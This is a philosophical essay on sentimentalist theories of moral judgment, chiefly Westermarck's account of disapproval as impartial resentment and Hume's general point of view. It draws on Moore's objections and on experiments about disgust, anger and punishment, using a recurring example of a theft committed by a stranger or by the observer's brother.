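# Moral Sentiment Theories and the Impartiality of Moral Disapproval

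## Moral judgment, feeling and impartiality: the background

Moral sentiment theory, or sentimentalism, is the view that moral ideas such as "wrong" and "good" depend on feelings of disapproval and approval. It took shape in Britain in the early eighteenth century and still has defenders in philosophy and psychology. It appeals partly because it makes few assumptions. Antti Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, describes a view on which human reactions such as outrage and admiration are fundamental to ethics, so we need not assume a moral reality beyond the natural world. However, feelings vary with a person's attachments, whereas we expect a judgment that an act is wrong to hold no matter who makes it. Leading sentimentalists have therefore called feelings "moral" only if they are impartial, or at least seem so to the person who has them. Experiments and field studies can help to establish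 how far human disapproval meets that description.

### A theft in two versions

A woman learns that a man took three hundred euros from the till of a small shop while the owner was in the back room. Neither she nor the thief had ever met the owner. In one version of the story the thief is a stranger to her, and in the other he is her brother. Everything else is the same, including the sum, the owner's loss, the thief's reasons and her certainty about the facts. She is the observer, the thief is the wrongdoer, and the shop owner is the victim.

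The observer may dislike the theft without judging it wrong. If the thief is her brother, she may wish he had not stolen the money because the news embarrasses her or leaves her with a lawyer's bill, even if she sees nothing wrong in stealing. People do not regard everything they dislike, or even everything that angers them, as morally wrong. Kauppinen makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), against psychological theories that trace moral judgment to flashes of liking and disliking. The Scottish philosopher David Hume located the difference in what a speaker expects of an audience. When a man calls someone his enemy, he speaks for himself, and his listeners can accept the description without sharing his hostility, but when he calls someone vicious, he expects them to share his disapproval. Similarly, a stranger can agree that the observer's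 brother let her down and feel nothing, but if she says that he did wrong, she is asking the stranger to condemn him too.

A theory that founds moral judgment on feeling therefore has to say which feelings it means, and sentimentalists have given different answers. Francis Hutcheson argued in 1725 that people have a moral sense, which makes actions agreeable or disagreeable to them before they think of any advantage to themselves. Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), derived moral approval from sympathy, meaning the sharing of others' feelings, and held that we correct it from a general point of view. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), explained sympathy as imagining oneself in another's place, and took as his standard the sympathy of an impartial spectator, an informed onlooker with no stake in the matter. Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and anthropologist,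 argued from 1906 onwards that moral disapproval is a form of resentment that the person feeling it takes to be impartial. Present-day sentimentalists also differ. Shaun Nichols (2004) appeals to rules against acts that would upset us even without the rules, Jesse Prinz (2007) to dispositions to feel emotions such as anger and guilt, and Michael Slote (2010) to empathy with the motives of the person who acts.

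Hume and Smith thus distinguish moral feelings from other feelings partly by how they arise. Kauppinen's *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem* proposes that moral attitudes characteristically result from sympathising impartially with the people an act affects. Kauppinen accepts that we do not always reach our moral judgments this way, and he treats this as a challenge his account has to meet.

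### Three claims about feeling

Discussions of sentimentalism often fail to distinguish three claims: that feelings cause moral judgments, that moral concepts refer to feelings, and that nothing beyond feelings makes moral judgments true. Applied to the theft, the causal claim is that the observer's anger leads her to think the thief did wrong. The conceptual claim is that her thought is about what provokes or deserves such anger. The claim about truth is that nothing apart from such responses makes her thought correct. Kauppinen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats these claims as logically independent, so a person can hold one and reject the others. He adds a further claim about knowledge, that suitable feelings help to justify moral beliefs.

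The causal claim is psychological and the easiest to test. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that most moral judgments come from fast, automatic reactions that involve at least a little feeling, and that people usually reason afterwards to defend the judgment they have already made. In support of this view, brain areas that researchers associate with social emotion are consistently active when people make moral judgments, and people with damaged emotional capacities struggle with moral evaluation. Some experiments also found that a disgusting environment changed people's moral judgments, but Kauppinen (2022) reports in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?* that these results have not replicated well, and that the effect may disappear once one allows for journals' preference for noteworthy findings.

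The philosopher Joshua May (2018) concludes that emotion plays a modest part in moral judgment, which comes mostly from reasoning, much of it automatic and unconscious. He points to how sensitive people's judgments are to features such as whether a harm was intentional. His criticism applies most strongly to feelings unrelated to the act being judged, such as disgust at a bad smell, whereas the observer's anger is about the theft itself. A sentimentalist can also grant that the observer begins by reasoning about facts, such as whether the thief believed the owner owed him the money or meant to put it back, and maintain that feeling leads her from those facts to the verdict. Kauppinen finds no consensus on how much emotion influences moral judgment, though he considers the influence larger than many people used to think.

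The conceptual claim is about what the observer means by "wrong". In the simplest version, she is reporting her own disapproval. G. E. Moore raised the standard objection in 1912. If a friend of the thief replies that the theft was not wrong, the two plainly disagree. But if each were only reporting a feeling, both reports could be true, so they would not be disagreeing.

Sentimentalists can respond in several ways. One is to say that "wrong" refers to the disapproval of a well-informed and impartial person, so that the observer and the friend make incompatible claims about a single standard. Another, which Joshua Gert (2015) describes in *Moral sentimentalism*, is to say that calling the theft wrong means that it merits disapproval, not that it causes it. Expressivists such as Allan Gibbard, more radically, deny that the observer is describing feelings at all. On Gibbard's account, she expresses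 her acceptance of norms that make it appropriate for the thief to feel guilt and for others to resent him, and she and the friend disagree much as two people do who want incompatible things. This view abandons the conceptual claim as stated but keeps feeling central to moral thought.

Nichols, himself a sentimentalist, objects in *Sentimentalism naturalized* that the contemporary accounts avoid the old difficulties only by making moral judgment far more complex than it plausibly is in everyday practice. The objection has some force in the theft case. The observer condemns the thief within a moment of hearing the news, so she probably did not first work out what an ideal judge would feel. An account of the standard her verdict should meet may still be correct, but it would not describe how she reached that verdict.

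Westermarck (1932) argued in *Ethical Relativity* that moral judgments cannot be objectively valid because they originate in emotion. Their emotional origin alone does not support that conclusion. Gert describes theories on which we detect objective, external properties through our sentiments, much as we could detect heat by feeling it and then discover its nature. If such a theory is right, the observer's anger could cause her judgment and also be a response to a wrongness that would exist without it. J. L. Mackie accepted that people project their feelings onto the world, but he thought that moral judgments purport to describe facts independent of feeling. Since he believed that there are no such facts, he concluded that all positive moral judgments are false.

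A well-known objection to tying moral truth to people's actual feelings is that, if general approval made an act right, a society that came to approve of slavery would thereby have made slavery right. It is more natural to say that its members had become worse people. Many sentimentalists respond by appealing to the reactions of an idealised observer, who knows the facts and has no ties to the parties. Impartiality is important to this reply. Without it, if the woman in the example feels nothing against her brother, the theory would imply that the theft is wrong for her when a stranger commits it but unobjectionable when her brother does.

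### The rationalist alternative

Rationalists hold that we tell right from wrong by reasoning, and that feeling either follows the verdict or distorts it. In the version derived from Immanuel Kant, a person tests an act by asking whether everyone could consistently adopt the principle behind it. A principle about taking other people's money contains no names, so the result doesn't depend on who the thief is. Rationalists can therefore treat impartiality as part of the method, whereas sentimentalists must explain how feelings, which start from particular attachments, become impartial.

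The main sentimentalist arguments against rationalism, which Kauppinen sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Rationalist Arguments*, concern the limits of reason. Hutcheson held that reason shows us how to reach our ends but does not supply them. Learning that a hundred happy people are more than one gives us no motive to help the hundred, he argued, just as learning the same about stones gives us no motive to pile them up. Hume said that if we examine a wilful murder and consider only the act itself, we find motives, passions and thoughts, but no fact that constitutes its vice. Rationalists reply that Hume counted only comparing ideas and inferring matters of fact as reasoning, which excludes in advance the practical reasoning on which Kantians rely. The disagreement is narrower than it may sound, since Hume also thought that much reasoning must often come before the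 sentiment that settles the matter.

### Impartial observers and impartial rules

The word "impartial" applies both to the person who judges and to the rule by which she judges, and one can be impartial when the other is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses a definition by Bernard Gert (not Joshua Gert): a person is impartial in a certain respect, with regard to a certain group, if and only if what she does in that respect does not depend at all on which members of the group benefit or suffer. So to call someone impartial, we have to specify in what respect and towards whom. A professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee can be impartial among the candidates, and impartial among her children in the care she gives them, while preferring her own children to everyone else's. The observer of the theft can likewise pay for her brother's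 lawyer and nobody else's, and still be impartial in her disapproval.

Gert's definition has difficulty with rules that tell people to favour someone. In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Brad Hooker considers a rule that tells you to favour a friend or relative over someone with whom you have no connection when you could use your own time or money to give either about the same benefit. Anyone who follows this rule attends to who benefits. Hooker argues that she can still apply it impartially, because applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions the rule treats as relevant. A person can therefore judge impartially that parents should favour their own children. She holds this of all parents, including those she dislikes and those whose children compete with hers. The rule calls for partial conduct, but her judgment that it is a good rule need not depend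 on her own position.

The permission covers only a person's own resources. Hooker endorses John Cottingham's observation that a judge who decides a case in favour of her cousin is giving away something that isn't hers. Hooker also thinks that the size of the benefits matters, and that it would be wrong to give one's mother an extra minute of happy life when one could give a stranger an extra decade.

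Conversely, people can apply a rule with partiality even when it mentions nobody's relatives. Hooker imagines a man, Ivan, who has to reward workers in proportion to their contribution. Ivan counts physical strength for more than planning. This is a reasonable reading of "contribution", but he adopts it because he likes strong people, so he does not apply the rule impartially. The observer might apply the rule against stealing with a similar bias, describing her brother as having borrowed the money or dwelling on the pressure he was under, when she would not have looked for such excuses for a stranger. Bias can also influence the choice of a rule. Hooker's example is a man who campaigns for a code because it will benefit his own group and then applies it to everyone with perfect consistency.

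An impartial judge also does not have to believe in equal treatment. An elitist may hold that the powerful have rights that ordinary people lack, and expect anyone who judges correctly to agree, whatever their own rank. Westermarck similarly denied that the impartiality of moral judgments requires rules that apply to all human beings alike. Philosophers still dispute whether every justified form of favouritism ultimately rests on some impartial principle. A study of disapproval can leave that dispute open if it separates the observer's verdict on the act from her view of what she herself should do about it.

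Keeping them separate affects how one reads the evidence. Suppose the observer would report a stranger to the police but not her brother. She may think the theft less serious because he committed it. Or she may think it just as serious but believe that siblings have a special obligation to each other, meaning a duty to particular people because of a relationship. In that case she should be willing to say that a stranger's sister may keep silent too. One cannot tell which explanation is right from her refusal to report him, and would have to ask her how wrong the theft was and whether other people's siblings may do as she did.

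The theft case avoids most of these complications because so little differs between its two versions. In both, the thief and the shop owner are strangers to each other, and the owner loses the same three hundred euros. A duty of loyalty might give the observer a reason to treat her brother differently afterwards, but not to think that he wronged the owner any less. For theories that make impartiality the mark of moral feeling, researchers can therefore test whether disapproval stays the same when only the observer's own ties change.

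## How resentment becomes the idea of moral wrong

The woman in the theft example condemns the thief although she has lost nothing herself. A theory that derives "wrong" from anger has to explain why she is angry and how her feeling comes to look like a fact about the theft. Westermarck addresses both problems in chapters 3 to 5 of *Ethical Relativity*. He begins with resentment, which humans share with other animals, and explains how people come to feel it on behalf of others. He then derives the main moral concepts from resentment and its friendly counterpart, gratitude.

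Westermarck asked which emotions people must have had in order to form the concepts of right and wrong. His answer was moral disapproval and moral approval, which he classed as retributive emotions, meaning hostile or friendly attitudes towards someone as the cause of pain or pleasure. The psychologist William McDougall had objected that fear and disgust can prompt a moral judgment as well as anger. Westermarck agreed, but his question was about how the concepts first formed, and anyone who already has them can apply them in any mood.

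### From pain to resentment

Westermarck defines resentment as a hostile attitude towards a living being, or something taken for one, that is seen as a cause of pain. The pain may be mental, and he thinks contempt often angers people more than physical injury does. Anger is sudden resentment and revenge is a more deliberate kind, though he sees no sharp boundary between them.

He supposed that resentment developed out of protective reflexes. An animal that attacks whatever hurts it tends to remove the danger, so natural selection favoured the disposition. The earliest angry animals probably had no idea that their enemies suffered. But a successful attack causes suffering, and as intelligence grew, the attacker could come to want that suffering, eventually for its own sake. The economist Robert Frank has a related explanation of why people pursue those who cheat them even when they lose more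 by doing so than they can recover. As Kauppinen reports it, someone with a reputation for retaliating even at a loss is less likely to be cheated. Anger can deter cheats in this way only if it is partly insensitive to short-term advantage.

The theory depends on resentment having a target, because without one it could hardly develop into the thought that a particular person did wrong. The ethnologist S. R. Steinmetz had argued that revenge was originally undirected. Its purpose was to restore the injured person's sense of power, and any victim would do. Westermarck went through Steinmetz's cases and concluded that they show only that people in a passion, or people who cannot reach the offender, sometimes hit someone else. He also separated revenge from wounded pride. An author whose bad book gets a harsh review can repair his reputation by writing a better book, but if he tries to humiliate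 the critic instead, he wants the critic to suffer.

Westermarck held that moral disapproval keeps this desire to cause suffering, though the suffering need not be physical. Without it, he wrote, we would no more condemn a bad man than a poisonous plant. He therefore doubted that anyone can hate the sin and not the sinner. In his view, to hate an act is to hate the intention behind it, and he did not see how we could hate an intention without hating the person who has it. When some people told him that wrongdoing made them feel only sorrow or compassion, he replied that they did not understand their own minds. This reply is weak because it would let him dismiss any testimony against the theory. He was more persuasive when he asked whether even a determined opponent of retribution would feel the same sympathy for someone who suffers because of his own wrongdoing as for someone who suffers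 innocently.

### Resentment on someone else's behalf

On this account, retributive emotions are always responses to one's own pain, so an observer can be angry at the thief only if the shop owner's loss somehow pains the observer too. Association partly explains how this happens. We connect the signs of suffering with suffering, and may wince at a blow before the victim has reacted. But Westermarck thought that association alone would not produce what we ordinarily call sympathy. Someone who merely finds another's pain unpleasant to watch can get relief by walking away. Walking away would not have relieved the good Samaritan, because it would have frustrated his wish to help the wounded traveller.

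Westermarck calls the missing element the altruistic sentiment, an affection that disposes us to promote another's welfare. When we feel affection as well as sympathy for someone, an injury to them pains us and we turn against whoever caused it. Westermarck calls this sympathetic resentment, and he believed that other animals feel it too. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler found that if he punished a chimpanzee in front of its group, even by pulling its ear, a small and weak member might run up, try to hold his arm and finally start hitting him. Charles Darwin reported that a little monkey at the London zoo attacked a large baboon to save a keeper who was its friend. These anecdotes make it plausible that a creature can retaliate for an injury to a companion without having any concept of wrong, though an observer can easily read too much into an animal's behaviour.

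In all of these cases the animal defends a companion. Westermarck accepted the implication that in humans, too, disinterested resentment extends only as far as affection does. Sympathetic resentment is disinterested, since the person who feels it has not been harmed herself, but it may still be highly partial, as when a mother is furious at anyone who hurts her child. Westermarck therefore counts it as moral disapproval only if the person who feels it also takes it to be impartial, and he traces this further element to the influence of custom.

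Contagion and simple aversion can also make people resent acts that did not harm them. In an infuriated crowd one man gets angry because another is angry, often without asking why, and children learn what is wrong largely from their parents' temper. Words such as "theft" and "murder" can also transmit the emotion, because they express condemnation as well as describing an act. Aversion makes people hostile towards those whose tastes, habits or opinions differ from their own, and an act that harms nobody may disgust them so much that they want the person who did it punished. Westermarck thought that such aversions had strongly influenced moral codes.

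This allows the theory to explain why people condemn harmless acts, which an account based only on sympathy with victims could not do. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because sympathy can explain the condemnation of any act that hurt someone, and aversion or contagion can explain the rest. A defender would need independent evidence of which process was at work. In the theft case, for example, if the observer's anger comes from sympathy with the owner, it should depend on what she learns about his loss, whereas anger she caught from her neighbours need not.

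### The parallel route from gratitude to approval

Approval develops in a similar way. Westermarck defines retributive kindly emotion as a friendly attitude towards a living being seen as a cause of pleasure. We call it gratitude when it is non-moral and includes a wish to give pleasure in return. He separates gratitude from a sense of debt, since a person can be anxious to repay a favour without feeling grateful. Resentment tends to remove a cause of pain and kindly emotion tends to keep a cause of pleasure close, and he attributes both to natural selection.

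Sympathy and affection then extend kindly emotion to benefits that other people receive. If someone helps a friend of ours, we share the friend's pleasure and feel well disposed towards the helper. Such a feeling counts as approval when we take it to be impartial.

The two emotions are not equally strong or common, however. Almost any creature can make an animal angry, but animals feel kindly only towards certain individuals, and in many species towards none. Westermarck's explanation was that only some species benefit from living in groups, and even those have many enemies and few friends. Among humans, envy also interferes. We may resent a benefit to our neighbour, and even the person who gave it, but when our neighbour is injured, we seldom have a comparable feeling that competes with our sympathy. This imbalance affects the next stage of the theory, in which disapproval accounts for more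 of our moral vocabulary than approval does.

### "Ought", "wrong" and "good"

People who repeatedly feel disapproval at a kind of conduct acquire a tendency to feel it, and come to treat this tendency as a quality of the conduct. Westermarck compares "wrong" to words such as "fearful" and "admirable". We call something fearful because people fear it, yet the word seems to describe the thing. He argues that "wrong" works the same way, except that we are less ready to notice that it comes from a feeling.

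This is why someone can judge an act wrong while feeling nothing. In Westermarck's view, we make most moral judgments by applying labels we learned along with the language. We hear that a man took someone else's property, classify this as theft, and call it wrong. The people who first used the word this way felt disapproval, but we need not feel it each time we repeat the judgment. A magistrate hearing her tenth theft case of the day may be bored and still sincerely judge that the thief did wrong. Westermarck requires only that when we sincerely call an act wrong, we recognise that we are apt to feel disapproval, or at least think we are.

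Westermarck is less clear about whose tendency counts. He explains how we learn the word by referring to emotions in ourselves or in the people who taught us, but he explains what would make a moral judgment true by referring to the speaker's own tendency. Suppose a man grew up in a village where everyone condemned working on Sunday, and he still calls it wrong out of habit, though it would no longer arouse any disapproval in him. He is using the word as he learned it, but his judgment is false if its truth depends on his own tendency. Westermarck observes that people are often hypocrites in their moral judgments, but this man may be sincere and simply not have noticed that he has changed.

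The American philosopher Brand Blanshard, who rejected the theory, draws a different consequence from it in *Subjectivism*, a chapter of *Reason and Goodness* (1961). He argues that if moral judgments were about our favourable or unfavourable feelings, they would hardly ever be mistaken, because people seldom mistake one kind of feeling for the other. We don't usually think moral judgments are so rarely mistaken.

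Westermarck derives the moral "ought" from disapproval. When I say that you ought to keep a promise, I express a wish to influence you, and I have in mind that you might not keep it. The "ought" is moral because breaking the promise tends to arouse disapproval. Every "ought" therefore contains a prohibition, and nobody would lay down a rule if he had never imagined anyone breaking it. When asked why he had set no penalty for killing one's father, the Athenian lawgiver Solon is said to have replied that he did not suppose anyone would do it.

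To call an act a duty is to say that the opposite conduct would be wrong. We apply "wrong" only to conduct, whereas we can also call a person's character bad. Westermarck attributes this difference to the model of a law, which can require people to act in certain ways but not to have a certain character. He derives "right" from disapproval too. We call it right to pay a debt, though we do not normally admire people for paying what they owe. We mean that paying conforms to duty, so not paying would have been wrong. This is also why he thinks that rightness, unlike goodness and badness, has no degrees.

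"Good", in its moral sense, comes from approval and implies a kindly feeling towards the person who acts. A father who supports his children does what is right, but we do not usually say that he has done a good deed. Since "good" and "duty" come from different emotions, the theory allows for acts beyond duty, which we praise people for doing but would not blame them for leaving undone. G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* had instead defined duty as the action that will cause more good than any possible alternative. Westermarck objected that, on this view, a man who took every care to choose well would have acted wrongly if an unforeseeable event made his choice turn out badly. Westermarck's own account is closer on this point to how people ordinarily speak. But this usage shows only that the concepts differ, and a philosopher who thought that we perceive duty and goodness by reason could accept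 the same distinctions.

### Moore's objection

Moore's best-known criticism of Westermarck's theory concerns disagreement. *The Nature of Moral Philosophy* (Moore 1922) treats the theory as one of the most plausible attempts to make moral judgments purely psychological, and states it fairly. Moore takes Westermarck to claim that someone who calls an act wrong is judging it to be of a sort that tends to make her indignant, whether or not she feels indignant at that moment.

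Even so, Moore argues, "wrong" would then mean something different for each speaker, much as "I" refers to a different person. If I say that I came from Cambridge today and you say that you did not, we have not contradicted each other. In the same way, the observer and the thief's friend would not contradict each other about the theft. People could never differ in opinion on a moral question, and everyone who has ever believed otherwise would have made a mistake so gross that it is hard to believe. *The Reading Selection from Ethics*, taken from Moore's 1912 book, also argues that if each of us is only asserting that we have a certain feeling towards an action, the same action will quite often be both right and wrong.

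Moore adds that, on Westermarck's theory, calling a morality higher can only mean that it is one's own. Yet many people think that someone who believes in doing good to his enemies has a higher morality than someone who recognises duties only to friends and compatriots, and Westermarck had himself written of higher refinement in moral beliefs.

Westermarck replies that when one person calls a dish disagreeable and another disagrees, we naturally say that they have different opinions, although each would probably admit, if challenged, that he was only expressing his own feelings. We speak of an experience as if it were a quality of the dish, and we use the word "opinion" for both judgments and feelings. Westermarck also quotes Moore's admission that people do not always clearly distinguish their feelings about an action from their opinion on whether it is right. He sees nothing inconsistent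 in using terms such as "higher" morality to express his own moral feelings. He grants that most people mean more than this by such terms, but denies that what they mean is therefore true.

The food example weakens Moore's argument because it shows that two people can appear to contradict each other when they are only expressing different tastes. But the comparison with moral disagreement fails, because someone who has called a dish disagreeable will readily settle for saying that he doesn't like it, while the observer who has said "the theft was wrong" is unlikely to settle for "thefts like that tend to make me indignant". She will give reasons, and if her friend remains unmoved, she will think he is mistaken. The food example doesn't explain this difference, which an account of moral language has to do.

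Westermarck can explain some moral disagreement, because he insists that emotions depend on beliefs. If we are indignant at a lie and then learn that it was told to save someone's life, our indignation ceases and may give way to approval. The observer and the friend may therefore be arguing about the facts of the theft, and each may hope that changing the other's beliefs will change the other's feelings. This is genuine disagreement, and it probably accounts for a large share of moral argument. But it does not explain how two people can agree on all the facts and still think they disagree about whether an act was wrong.

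For those cases he could appeal to his view that people who make ordinary moral judgments mistakenly claim that those judgments are valid for everyone. The observer and the friend would then contradict each other after all, since each claims a validity that the other denies. Westermarck draws a comparison with the sentence "the sun sets", which was false when people meant that the sun moved but can be true now that we mean something else. If he is proposing a similar revision for "wrong", Moore has not refuted him by showing that people currently mean more than a report of their own tendencies. But Moore's objection then applies to the revised meaning, because two people who used "wrong" only for what tends to arouse their own disapproval could no longer contradict each other by saying "wrong" and "not wrong".

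The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson avoided this problem by adopting expressivism, on which moral judgments do not report feelings and are neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore at first conceded that this view had as good a claim to be true as his own, but he soon returned to his earlier position and said he could not imagine what had induced him to consider abandoning it. Stevenson's view fits much of Westermarck's psychology, since Westermarck already thought that "ought" involves a wish to influence others. But to adopt it, Westermarck would have had to give up his claim that "this is good" is a proposition, and therefore true or false.

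Moore's argument thus refutes the claim that "wrong", as people use it, refers to a tendency in the speaker, but it does not count against the view that people would never have formed the concept without a disposition to disapprove.

Blanshard raises a further difficulty about time. Historians say that many thousands of women were burned as witches in the fifteenth century. When we say that their suffering was bad, he argues, we mean something that would be true even if we had never lived, so we cannot be reporting how those events affect us. Westermarck had answered a similar objection from W. D. Ross, who pointed out that if an act aroused approval for the first time today, we would not say that it had only now become good. Westermarck replied that a tendency to approve is different from an actual feeling, so an act can have been good before anyone approved of it. This reply deals with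 acts that nobody has yet noticed, but it is less helpful with Blanshard's case, where we imagine that the person with the tendency does not exist either.

### Does emotion produce the verdict?

Whether emotion gave rise to moral concepts is partly a historical question. Experiments on adults who already have these concepts can provide only indirect evidence, by testing whether feelings influence the moral judgments people make now. Much of this research has used disgust, because experimenters can easily induce it by means unrelated to the act participants are judging.

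In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies that induced disgust before or during a moral judgment. On average, disgusted participants judged more severely by 0.11 of a standard deviation, a small effect. When the researchers corrected for an apparent bias toward publishing positive results, the estimate fell to −0.01, or practically nothing.

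In *A Bad Taste in the Mouth* (2011), Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and found that those who had the bitter one judged a series of acts more harshly. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment at several sites with 1,137 participants in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (2020) and did not find a reliable difference.

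These results are strong evidence against the idea that any unpleasant feeling makes people more condemning. They are weaker evidence against Westermarck's theory, which concerns hostility towards someone as the cause of pain. A person who dislikes a drink has nobody to resent, except perhaps the experimenter. Studies of anger are therefore more relevant. *Sound Morality* (Angelika Seidel and Jesse Prinz, 2013) reported that irritating noise made people judge offences against other persons more severely, whereas the sound of vomiting had this effect for acts that people tend to regard as unnatural. Given what happened to the earlier disgust results, this finding needs large replications before it can count as strong evidence.

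In *Rage and Reason* (1999), Julie Goldberg, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock made participants angry by showing them a serious crime, then asked them to judge unrelated cases in which someone had caused harm. Some participants learned that the criminal had been punished, some learned that he had escaped punishment, and the rest did not learn what happened to him. The groups were about equally angry, but anger led to harsher judgments of the unrelated cases only among those who believed that the criminal had escaped punishment.

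The result fits better with the view that anger at a wrong includes a demand for retribution that lasts until someone meets it. This is close to how Westermarck understood resentment. If anger simply made people judge whatever came next more harshly, all three groups should have become harsher. But the result also shows that equal amounts of anger can have different effects depending on what people believe, so the emotion did not determine the verdict by itself. The participants were also judging how responsible people were for harm and how severely to punish them, and someone can recommend a harsher punishment without thinking the act more wrong.

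An experiment would be more informative if it varied the observer's anger at the act she is judging, but it is hard to change only her anger. To make her angrier at the thief, an experimenter would usually have to tell her something new, such as that the owner was poor or that the thief laughed afterwards. These facts also give her a reason to judge the theft more severely, so a study might find that anger and condemnation rise together without showing which produced the other.

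### Do people punish for desert?

Westermarck also claimed that punishment springs from retributive feeling, even among people who defend it on other grounds. If its sole purpose were to deter crime, he argued, it might sometimes be more effective to punish an offender's children, and the state would have no reason not to. The state would also have to threaten the heaviest penalties where the temptation was greatest, though we normally regard strong temptation as an excuse. If the sole purpose were to reform offenders, someone who had committed one terrible crime might soon go free, because such people are often easily reformed, while a habitual drunkard might stay in prison for life. There would also be no reason to punish someone beyond reform.

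The philosopher Carveth Read replied that a supporter of deterrence need not disregard the feelings or rights of the innocent. Westermarck asked why their feelings should count for more than the offender's, if making either suffer served the same purpose. This is a good objection to someone who recognises no aim except deterrence, but not to someone who thinks the state may pursue deterrence only within limits set by people's rights and has an independent argument for those rights. The examples show that ordinary ideas of just punishment do not follow from deterrence or reform alone, but not that resentment is the only other possible source.

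Westermarck had an explanation for why people are attracted to theories that justify punishment by deterrence or reform rather than retribution. Resentment tends to remove a cause of pain, so the acts people resent are largely those they have reason to deter. And a person's anger often subsides when the offender sincerely repents, which makes it natural to think that punishment was meant to reform him. Westermarck concluded that those who reject retribution are influenced by the emotion they argue against.

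In *Why Do We Punish?*, Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson (2002) tested whether people punish to deter crime or to give offenders what they deserve. They described offences to participants and varied features that matter more to one of these aims than to the other. In the first study, with 336 people, the sentences that participants recommended depended strongly on how serious and morally offensive the crime was. They did not depend on how common such crimes were or how likely they were to be detected, although deterring crime would require harsher sentences when offenders are rarely caught. A second study, with 329 people, supported the same model of how participants reached their decisions. In a third, with 351 people, participants strongly supported deterrence as a theory, but the sentences they gave still followed what the offender deserved.

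The insensitivity to detection is the strongest part of this evidence. Punishing serious crimes more harshly could be meant as either retribution or prevention, since there is more reason to prevent a grave crime than a trivial one. The third study also supports Westermarck's suspicion that people misunderstand why they punish. But people can believe that offenders deserve punishment without feeling resentment. A follower of Kant might calmly work out what each offender deserves and recommend the same sentences. So the study supports the claim that punishment is retributive more than the claim that resentment makes it so.

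Economists have found that people will also pay to see others punished. In experiments that Kauppinen describes, participants gave up their own money to have money taken from someone who had kept most of a windfall and left a stranger with little or nothing. Punishing others may benefit the punishers in the long run by showing that they are reliable partners. Kauppinen thinks that people do not usually calculate this benefit, and that they punish thieves because they consider theft wrong. This explanation allows for strong anger, but it places the judgment before the punishment and leaves open whether the anger came before the judgment.

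### What survives if the feeling comes second

Westermarck could accept much of the view that people usually recognise an act as wrong by classifying it, and that their anger accompanies or follows this recognition. He says himself that most judgments are labels, and that thought and knowledge greatly influence moral judgment. But he denies that indignation could always have depended on a prior judgment, because someone had to feel disapproval before there was any concept of wrong to apply.

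His theory can also accommodate Joshua May's point that moral judgments depend on whether a harm was intentional, because resentment depends on this too. If someone treads on my foot and I learn that he was pushed, I am likely to stop resenting him. A judgment that takes intention into account may therefore still depend on an emotion. If so, we cannot measure how much reasoning contributes to moral judgment by counting the features of an act that people respond to.

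Even those who give emotion a central place, however, disagree about the origin. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom Kauppinen discusses, suggests that people first learned to govern themselves by norms when they obeyed commands out of fear of a dominant individual. His account traces the sense of "ought" to the person who might be punished, whereas Westermarck traces it to the people who disapprove and regards the command as a product of their disapproval. The two accounts could describe different sides of the same development, since a command needs both someone to enforce it and someone to obey, but there would then be as much reason to include fear in the idea of duty as resentment.

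Resentment may already contain a moral thought. The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes that it arose when early humans began to hunt together and depended on each other to do their part. In Kauppinen's account of this proposal, if I resent you for failing to do your share, I am angry and also assume that you would be upset with me if I had failed in the same way. If this assumption is part of resentment, resentment cannot explain how people first came to think that others had failed to do what they should. Westermarck avoids this circularity by treating resentment as only hostility towards a cause of pain, which a chimpanzee can feel. But nearly everything distinctive of moral disapproval must then come from the added assumption of impartiality.

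Westermarck's account of degrees of wrongness is harder to defend. He thought that we judge acts more or less wrong according to how strongly we are disposed to disapprove of them, and he took this as evidence that the concept of moral wrong comes from emotion. Blanshard replies that brightness and loudness also have degrees, yet we still regard them as qualities of things. If anger only accompanies a judgment, its strength may vary while the judgment stays the same. An observer may be less angry about a theft by her brother than about one by a stranger, because she is fond of him, and yet consider the two equally wrong. A test of whether her disapproval is impartial should therefore separately measure her anger, how wrong she thinks the act was, and the punishment she would choose.

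## How Hume, Smith and later theorists correct for biased feeling

If the observer is less angry with her brother than she would be with a stranger, but still thinks the theft equally wrong, her judgment seems to come from something other than her anger. Hume raised this difficulty against his own theory in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of the *Treatise*. He derived moral approval from sympathy, and we sympathise more with people near us than with people far away, and more with acquaintances and compatriots than with strangers and foreigners. Yet we approve of the same moral qualities equally in China and in England. If approval stays the same while sympathy varies, it is hard to see how approval could come from sympathy.

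Hume first answered that the objection applies equally to every other theory. Whatever its source, the pleasure we get from the virtues of someone who lived in Greece two thousand years ago is less lively than the pleasure we get from those of a close friend. But this answer works only against people who already agree that approval is a feeling. A rationalist would accept the observation and conclude that approval is not a feeling. Hume therefore also had to explain how judgments that come from feelings can be steadier than those feelings.

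### Hume's general point of view

Hume's explanation is practical. Each of us stands in a particular position towards other people, and that position keeps changing, since a stranger may soon become a friend. If we judged people only from our own position, we would constantly contradict each other and could hardly discuss anyone's character. To avoid this, we settle on a general point of view and judge from it, whatever our own situation.

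To take up this point of view, we first set aside our own interest. We do not blame a man merely for opposing us when his own interest is at stake, because we know that some selfishness is part of human nature. We then sympathise with the man himself and with the people who have dealings with him. Hume chose these people because spectators' own interests differ, and only the interests of the person being judged and of those around him look the same to every spectator. In the theft case, the observer would set aside her embarrassment and her lawyer's bill and think about the shop owner. Strictly speaking, Hume would have her judge the thief's character, because he thought that actions matter morally only as signs of lasting traits. She might ask what it is like to do business with a man who empties the till when nobody is looking, and the answer is the same whether or not he is her brother.

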